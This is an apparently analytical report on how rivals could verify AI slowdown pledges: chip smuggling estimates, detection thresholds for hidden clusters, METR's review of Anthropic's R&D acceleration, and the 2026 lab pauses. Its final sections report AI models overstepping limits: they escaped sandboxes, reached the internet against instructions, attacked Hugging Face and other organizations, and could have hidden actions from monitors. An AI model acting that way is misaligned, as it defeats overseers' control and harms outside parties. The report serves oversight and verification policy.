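Sales records don't show where a chip goes when its first buyer secretly passes it on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many restricted chips had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each was likely to sell, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate of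 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The researchers assumed between 10 and 80 percent, with a middle value of 25 percent based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. With Axelrod's payoffs, a 25 percent chance of detection would deter a state from cheating if the punishment were permanent, but not if it were only tit-for-tat. A state hiding a cluster would probably be more careful than a smuggler, but foreign intelligence services would also be looking for the cluster.

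A chip can have a known owner and still be missing. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch's model allows for none having gone there. But if such reports are right, some of the 15.7 million chips that Epoch traced are no longer with the company it traced them to. They still count toward the world total, because Nvidia sold them.

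Smuggled chips are also less hidden from Beijing than from Washington. Selling them is not illegal in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. If smuggling explains the difference, Chinese customs officers recorded shipments that Malaysian officers did not. If the Chinese government wanted an agreement, it could therefore probably count smuggled chips more accurately than American analysts can.

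The smuggled chips are spread among many owners, not gathered in one secret supercomputer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave a figure, the average stock was between 400 and 1,200 chips. Dealers told reporters about orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one for 2,000. A government that wanted a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would have to gather them from many owners, who would all know about it. Epoch's estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow.

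### Permits and satellite photographs

Epoch AI's public catalog shows how much outsiders can find without a spy agency. In late November 2026 it covered 96 AI data centers totaling 19.6 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand. Epoch's *Methodology* estimates that the catalog included 45 percent of the world's AI compute on 6 November, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. The lower figure of 15 percent in *How to Catch a GPU* dates from November 2025, when the catalog covered 13 large American sites.

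The other 55 percent is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and knows the United States best. It says that many data centers below 100 megawatts (MW) are missing and could add up to a lot of compute.

Epoch usually learns of a site from news, company announcements or social media, and then looks for permits. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators and often the address, owner and building plans. This gives a rough idea of how much power the builder expects to use, but plans change and backup generators sometimes cover only part of the load. Permits can be useful for sites of any size, but many local governments do not put them online, and practice varies even more between countries.

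Builders may also exceed their permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI obtained permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, where photographs from an airplane showed 35 in the spring of 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite photograph that October showed 12.

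Cooling equipment gives a better measure of what a builder has installed. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power they can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. Most estimates are less precise, and Epoch expects 80 percent of its figures for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once wrongly calculated a capacity of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of chips.

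Satellites work best for tracking changes at a known site. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. The Federation's analyst found that a photograph taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Satellites can also confirm that construction has stopped. Epoch's photographs show that Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin data center in January 2025. A halt in construction is a good first step for reciprocal restraint because a rival can check it without permission.

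Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is much harder. The Federation's study concentrates on data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that even these may look too generic for analysts to discover from photographs alone. *How to Catch a GPU* considers satellite detection reliable above 10 MW, based on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers. The classifier identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. But recognizing a data center in a photograph is easier than searching a whole country for one. The two judgments are compatible if the 10 MW threshold applies when analysts already have some idea where to look.

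### Electricity

Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 MW day and night, while most businesses use less power after closing time, so a utility would notice the customer running them. It might not know what the customer was doing, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation to see the customer's power records.

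Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use. They thought this was too little for power use to help much in finding secret data centers.

Other methods have narrower uses. Most of the network traffic in a training run stays inside the data center, where outside listeners cannot intercept it. Instruments that detect vibration or noise from cooling machinery must be close to the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

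### Where detection fails

*How to Catch a GPU* brings these methods together by asking what an observer would notice as a cluster gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from above | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
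| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning on something the size of a shipping container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could still find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody were trying to hide them. If an owner were trying, outsiders could not rule out hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, which shows that clusters of that size can be detected but not that smaller ones would escape detection. Intelligence agencies may do better. They also say little about how likely a search is to succeed in any given month, which a government would need to know to estimate how long its lead protects it.

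A data center that stays under a given power threshold can hide more compute in some countries than in others. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for computing, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts. At Huawei's rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 21 MW, about twice the size at which Clymer's classifier began to work. American chips provide more compute in the same space and for the same power, so smuggling them increases both how much compute China has and how much it could hide.

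The missing chips also matter more in estimates of China's compute than in estimates of America's. On Epoch's figures, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, so a hidden million would add about 50 percent. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If that share applied to the 20.2 million, a hidden million would add only about 7 percent to the American total. Undiscovered clusters are therefore a larger concern for American analysts than for Chinese analysts, who have more reason to ask what the many known American clusters are doing.

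### What a hidden cluster could train

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose a training run achieves 40 percent of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so a cluster of 10,000 would perform:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Outside estimates of training compute are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. In those ninety days, the hidden cluster could therefore supply one and a half times the compute used to train GPT-4, but only 6 percent of that used for Grok 4.

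Proposed treaty limits are just as far apart. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, would set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long hidden clusters of two sizes would take to reach each limit.

| Total training compute | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (stricter limit) | 3 days | 7 hours |
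| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 58 days | 6 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 4 years | 5 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (looser limit) | 8 years | 10 months |

The times in the table could be too long. Epoch believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is about twice as fast. At that speed, every time would halve and the ninety-day total would rise to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Outsiders would be very unlikely to catch a breach of the stricter limit while it was happening. A cluster of 10,000 chips would exceed it within three days, and a cluster of 1,000 would do so in about a month. Governments could enforce the limit only if they already knew where nearly all the chips were, so the draft calls for monitoring any cluster above 16 H100s. The looser limit is much easier to police from outside, but it would allow a training run twice the size of Grok 4's.

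Miotti and colleagues would also forbid any cluster faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre any faster than 10²⁰. These limits equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, the two ends of the range in which a determined owner might escape notice. A cluster at Miotti's limit is about the smallest that outsiders can find even when its owner isn't hiding it. Both proposals would also require licenses for much smaller clusters, starting at roughly 100 H100s for Miotti and 1,000 for Aguirre, which outsiders could rarely find on their own.

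A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would not keep a cheating rival at the frontier for long. Fithian's estimate implies that the cluster would need at least three to five years to train another GPT-6 Astra. It would still be plenty for research, because it could run 1,250 of Barnett's eight-chip experiments at once.

### Who is using the chips, and for what

A rival can find a data center without learning who is using it. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, often under deals that do not reveal which buildings they use. Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its search and advertising products, and outside customers, and Epoch says it does not know which use takes the most.

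Power use is a weak guide to whether a company has stopped training, because a site that switched to serving customers might draw just as much. Epoch puts average power use at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so a fall could also be due to ordinary idle time or maintenance. Thermal images may eventually show whether a cluster is running, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can distinguish heat sources 3.5 meters across, and the Federation's study suggests using such images to examine working data centers.

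Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) begins to estimate, from financial and other evidence, how five leading developers divide their compute among research, training and inference. These estimates can show a trend over months, but a rival would want to know whether a particular training run had stopped last week. That takes access to the chips or their records. A rival therefore cannot check from outside whether a developer has kept a promise to stop training on existing chips, even though that promise would have the quickest effect.

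### Why the hidden share grows

The largest data centers are getting easier to see. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A developer that wants the best model in the world will probably still need a very large cluster. But a treaty might aim to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, and the compute needed to reach that level falls as methods improve.

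A cluster of 10,000 H100s can now supply about one sixteenth of Grok 4's training compute in ninety days. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by 3x a year, one of the middle estimates, then after two and a half years the same cluster could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in ninety days. At 6x a year, that point would come after about a year and a half. Both periods may be too short, since some improvements help less in smaller runs and a pause might slow research.

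Better chips have a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt rises about 1.6x a year. At that rate, a 10 MW building full of new chips could do about four times as much calculation three years from now as it can today. An agreement could prevent this by keeping new chips out of undeclared buildings, but people could still improve the methods they use on the old chips.

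Distributed training makes computing power easier to hide by spreading one training run over several data centers. Google trained its early Gemini models this way, using fast connections between sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run on 100,000 H100s at twenty sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked, but together they could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days, more than half of Grok 4's total. They think a state could tolerate the extra cost, even if it were 30 percent. The method would still have to work at this scale over slower connections, and they based their view on what they called a cursory reading of the research. If they are right, the total number of missing chips matters more to an inspector than the size of any one building.

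They would therefore follow chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for data centers. Fewer than twenty factories make the chips that matter, and most data centers do not contain AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of an agreement. But the number of chips sold before then keeps growing. Epoch finds that the computing power sold each quarter has increased about 2.5x a year since 2024. If that continues and 5 percent of chips still go unaccounted for, a government that starts counting a year later will have to look for roughly 2.5 million missing H100-equivalents instead of 1 million.

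## How visible internal use of models and research talent are

Even with a complete register of chips, a rival would not know what a developer uses them for. A developer can use its newest models in its own research, where outsiders see neither the models nor the work. Researchers are easier to count, but a rival can infer less from their number as models do more of the work.

### Why a release comes late

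A developer can use a model internally as soon as training has made it useful. Outsiders get it only after safety testing and commercial preparation, sometimes without its most dangerous abilities and sometimes not at all. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) relays an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more capable than anything they have shipped. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some insiders want their companies to stop training new models, which gives them a reason to stress how powerful the current ones are. Staff are also arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did this, rivals could no longer judge their progress from their releases.

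A model can speed up the development of the next one without being released outside the company. It writes the code that researchers use to run experiments, and it can run some of the experiments itself and produce training material for other models. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI increased the share of its computing power that writes internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. If this work produces a better model sooner, the company has a better tool for developing the model after that.

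Outsiders learn less from a released model than they might expect, because they cannot use it as its maker does. The forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this guess but gives no calculation to support it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Even a much smaller multiple would matter, because a model solves more problems when it can make many attempts at each.

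### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to thezvi, its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of how efficient training had become, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive even for METR.

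Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points a rival would most want to check.

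The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI but calls that number very uncertain.

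If compute did not cause the speedup, the hidden share of progress has grown. In the earlier example, compute grew 5x a year and methods improved 3x, so methods accounted for 41 percent of 3.9 yearly doublings. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast and compute still accounts for 2.3 doublings a year, methods account for the other 5.1 of 7.4, or 69 percent. If methods were improving 6x a year before the speedup, their share rises from 53 to 75 percent.

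A company that stopped adding training compute could then still improve about 1.3 times as fast as it did before October 2025, when all its inputs were growing. This is an upper estimate. It assumes that Anthropic's compute grew at the industry's pace and that Anthropic would keep finding new methods during a freeze, although AI agents and experiments both need chips.

METR says its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in that conclusion.

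Staff reports are worse evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these estimates very little weight because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic counted one missing response as negative in an earlier survey.

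This kind of assessment would also be slow to detect a broken promise. After a year of test scores, including those of unreleased models, the interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A developer that promised to slow by half but secretly slowed by only a fifth would be hard to tell from one that had kept its promise. To check a promise within weeks, an assessor would have to look at the developer's work directly, such as which training runs it had started.

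### How far ahead the internal models are

The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three recent unreleased models, which Anthropic called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR could not publish most of the data, but it published a chart of scores. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, uses the chart to estimate the gap between unreleased and public models. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress on the recent trend of 29 points a year.

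The arithmetic is right, but the three weeks probably measure the wrong gap. dprkay treats the paired models as versions of the same underlying model. If so, the three weeks show how much better Anthropic's private version was than the one it released at about the same time, not how far its best internal model was ahead of its best public one. dprkay gives no such comparison for Model 4, the newest, and guesses that it belongs to Anthropic's largest family, Mythos.

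The longer a model stays in-house, the wider the gap. ChinaTalk allowed about two months for the time that American companies hold back their best models. At 29 points a year, that is nearly 5 points. Dividing 29 by METR's 1.9 gives the older pace, about 15 points a year, and a rival still improving at that pace would need almost four months to make the gain that the leader makes in two.

Wildeford overstates the case in arguing that the acceleration shows only when internal models are included. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7x in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9x is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

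The public models leave open a more important question, which is whether progress is now faster. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at them could argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept improving at its old rate. The internal scores make that hard to argue, since dprkay finds that a jump fits the data well only if growth afterwards is also faster, at about 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier rate.

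A rival would plan differently depending on whether its competitor jumped ahead once or is now progressing faster. After a single jump, the rival has a fixed distance to make up and could reasonably keep pausing. If the competitor has moved from 15 to 29 points a year, the distance grows by about 14 points every year, or eleven months of progress at the older pace. The rival would then fall further behind unless the competitor really slowed, and it would need better evidence that the competitor had.

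### What outsiders could have known without being told

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. This means Claude does the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, listed the 26 percent among reasons to doubt its caution, along with its heavy internal use of compute to speed up research. Nobody outside the company could have calculated the figure, because it depends on records of who did what on each task.

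Outsiders can sometimes learn more from a cruder number. Anthropic disclosed in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line were as good as before, every standard economic model he tried would imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He stressed that some of his colleagues disagreed and that nobody else had checked his mathematics.

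Output per researcher differs from the speed of progress because researchers also wait for experiments. Still, Kwa's July calculation was right about the direction when others were not. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They study the question full-time, so a government analyst with the same public evidence would probably have underestimated the speed-up too.

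Official statements can also be accurate and leave the wrong impression. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but had less than doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but could plausibly exceed 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

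This mattered because Anthropic treats faster research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If an agreement depended on such a threshold, rivals would need the estimate and its margin of error, not just a statement of whether the company had crossed it.

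Mathematicians outside a company can check proofs from its unreleased models without trusting the company or using the models. An unreleased OpenAI model attracted attention for its mathematical ability in May 2026, and in October the company published mathematical results from a model it had not released. In November, Axios reported, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had built with an unreleased research version of Claude. A correct proof shows that the company has at least that much ability. It does not show when the model was ready, how much compute the proof took, or whether the model is equally good at designing AI systems. The company also chooses when to publish.

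Accidents can also reveal unreleased models. Transformer reports that the OpenAI model that was in the news in May ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone who found the post could have learned something about an unreleased model before OpenAI announced the incident. When Hugging Face was attacked, it could see that someone had broken in, but the public learned from OpenAI that one of the models involved was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Rivals cannot count on such accidents, and better security would make them rarer.

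Some outsiders have had better access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and some private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A Chinese official could learn from this that an independent body had examined the models, but an American official has no comparable report on Chinese developers.

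Tests of public models may be losing some of their value as a check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge how fast progress is speeding up, because most research happens inside the leading companies. He defends the redactions by arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

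### Counting the researchers

People are easier to find than ideas, but estimates of their number vary widely. Scher settles on tens of thousands. The estimates he cites range from thousands, counting the technical staff of frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and everyone employed by AI chip companies. An intelligence service could not follow every programmer in the world, and if it watched a smaller group, a new approach might come from outside that group.

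Publications are the oldest trace of what researchers are working on. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this suggested a bomb project. The International Atomic Energy Agency now collects and analyzes scientific literature as part of its inspections, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. The method works best when scientists normally publish. The leading AI companies have published little about their training methods for years, so a rival learns almost nothing from another month with few papers.

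Hiring is more informative, partly because it contributes to progress. By dprkay's guess, the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5x to 2x a year. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, one as the biggest cause of the acceleration and the other as one of the two biggest. A rival can roughly estimate the growth in researcher numbers from job advertisements and professional profiles, but not the quality of the researchers.

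Job changes and travel are also clues. Many researchers announce new jobs, and governments hold border records. If several well-known specialists left their companies in the same month and none named a new employer, a foreign government would have reason to look closer. But a state that wanted to hide a project could let its recruits keep their old job titles and work where they already live.

Scher proposes more active ways to find out what people are doing. Intelligence agencies could use financial records to detect hiring and chip rentals. Inspectors could interview researchers, as inspectors under the treaty banning chemical weapons can interview staff at chemical plants, and the researchers' own governments could sit in to prevent abuse. Investigators could also pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who accepts.

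He also wants to pay informants. An American program gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant in an authoritarian state might need asylum for a whole family as well as money. Another proposal would have at least five employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no forbidden research was under way or planned, so that a company could not lie without involving several people.

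Most of these measures require a treaty, a court or a cooperative host. Two states matching each other's steps without an agreement could use only espionage, defectors and public records. Two companies would have even less, mainly what new recruits told them, and a recruit who passed on a former employer's secrets could be sued. All of the methods are also better at showing that people are working than at showing how far they have got.

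### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems take over the research, as Scher expects, a rival will learn nothing about a secret project by counting its researchers. That has not happened yet. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish reads the report as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions on its own. METR expects autonomous work to matter more soon. Benjamin Todd, also quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. A few months of steep growth are weak evidence for such a forecast, but if it is right, governments have about a year in which they can still learn much by tracking researchers.

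Counting researchers becomes less informative before that point. Suppose a company doubles its research staff in a year while AI doubles what each person can do. Its total research effort quadruples, but a rival who counts people sees only one of the two doublings. If AI instead made each person 12 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves, the rival would see about a fifth of the growth, measured in doublings.

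The problem is worse for models because they can be copied. A state that wants a foreign expert has to persuade that person to move or to betray an employer. A thief could use a stolen model for research, running as many copies as their chips allowed. Transformer warns that an insider could use a compromised AI to pass a model's weights to a foreign government. The theft might not appear in any hiring or travel records.

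The usual reply is that automated researchers need chips, which rivals can see. A rough calculation supports this for large secret projects. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that the company's researchers at the 90th percentile of AI use were using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August 2026, double the level five weeks earlier. dprkay guesses that the chart uses list prices and that the real cost is a tenth of that, or $750. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to run, $750 pays for about 16 of them around the clock. A thousand such researchers would keep about 16,000 chips busy, or more than 150,000 if the list price were the true cost.

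A determined owner might hide 16,000 chips but would struggle to hide 150,000. The secret project could start small, though it would also need chips for experiments and many more to train a model at the end. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially models small enough to run on consumer hardware. Counting chips would probably not reveal such a project until it tried to test its ideas at scale.

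The reply is weakest for the best-known companies. A developer with hundreds of thousands of chips in known buildings can move 16,000 of them from customers to its own agents without any change a satellite could photograph. Fithian estimates that pausing a run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would free 100,000 chips or more. At that level of spending, those chips could support the AI use of about 6,000 researchers, which is roughly the low end of Scher's range for the number of people in the whole field.

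Cost puts some limit on internal use. dprkay thinks spending per researcher can double only a few more times before companies can no longer afford it, though more efficient use might give them a few extra months. Shareholders and lenders would notice spending that large, but published accounts seldom separate compute used for internal research from compute used to serve customers. The company's own logs do separate them, recording what each agent was asked to do and how much computing it used, but a rival would need access to those logs.

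## What rivals could see of the pauses of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a total of three pauses, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the whole field, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI. None of this was reciprocal restraint as Osgood or Axelrod described it, because nobody made their next step depend on what a rival did. But the events show how much a rival would have known if it had wanted to match each step.

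| 2026 | Announcement | What an outsider could check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI has paused some training for two weeks | Almost nothing | Anthropic discloses a narrower pause on 31 August, probably for its own reasons |
| 12 September | Anthropic will let in independent evaluators | Who they are, when they start, what they publish | OpenAI pledges the same that day and signs narrower agreements in November |
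| 25 September | OpenAI has stopped training its most capable models | Almost nothing | No rival announces a matching pause |
| 25 September | The US and China will hold talks and warn each other of AI incidents | Whether they meet | Both governments confirm it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Whether each appoints an auditor | All six sign together |
| 20 November | Trump and Xi have agreed to keep humans in military decisions | Almost nothing | Xi also calls for human control of AI |

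### Pauses that outsiders learned about late

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said on 18 August that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. A competitor who judged OpenAI by its products would have concluded that it had not slowed down.

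On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests of its models and had stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's own models had also attacked outside organizations during tests, so each company had its own accident to deal with, even though Anthropic's pause could look like a response to OpenAI. Neither company offered to stay paused if the other did.

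Anthropic's pause was also partial. Two of the unreleased models in METR's data finished training between August and October, so a rival that had stopped training in response would have given up more than Anthropic did.

OpenAI's September pause is the best documented. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. It told the public on about 25 September. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Outsiders therefore knew about the pause for about its last six days, and OpenAI did not tell them it had ended until 22 days after it did.

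If a rival had stopped its own training on 25 September and waited for news that OpenAI had restarted, it would have paused for 28 days in response to an 11-day pause and fallen 17 days behind. Nobody would have broken a promise, since OpenAI had not promised to announce the restart. The 11-day pause was only 3 percent of a year's work, too little to show up in test scores as imprecise as those METR saw inside Anthropic.

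OpenAI did leave evidence of how it used the pause. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some reached the live internet, though the company found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's developers have since published a record of it. That public record is good evidence that OpenAI did the security work, but little evidence of whether it trained models in the meantime. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found more weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all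 the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### The offer OpenAI matched

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. Amodei was worried about AI's growing role in building its successors and about the Hugging Face attack, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give embedded evaluators (independent assessors who work inside a developer) ongoing access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

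Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so his offer contained no slowdown that a rival could have matched. Osgood's scheme starts with the concession, but Amodei wanted to establish a means of checking first, because he thought any later promise to slow down would depend on it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would adopt evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company matching another. A month later, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione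 dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic excluded user data, legal matters and the architecture of its models from this access.

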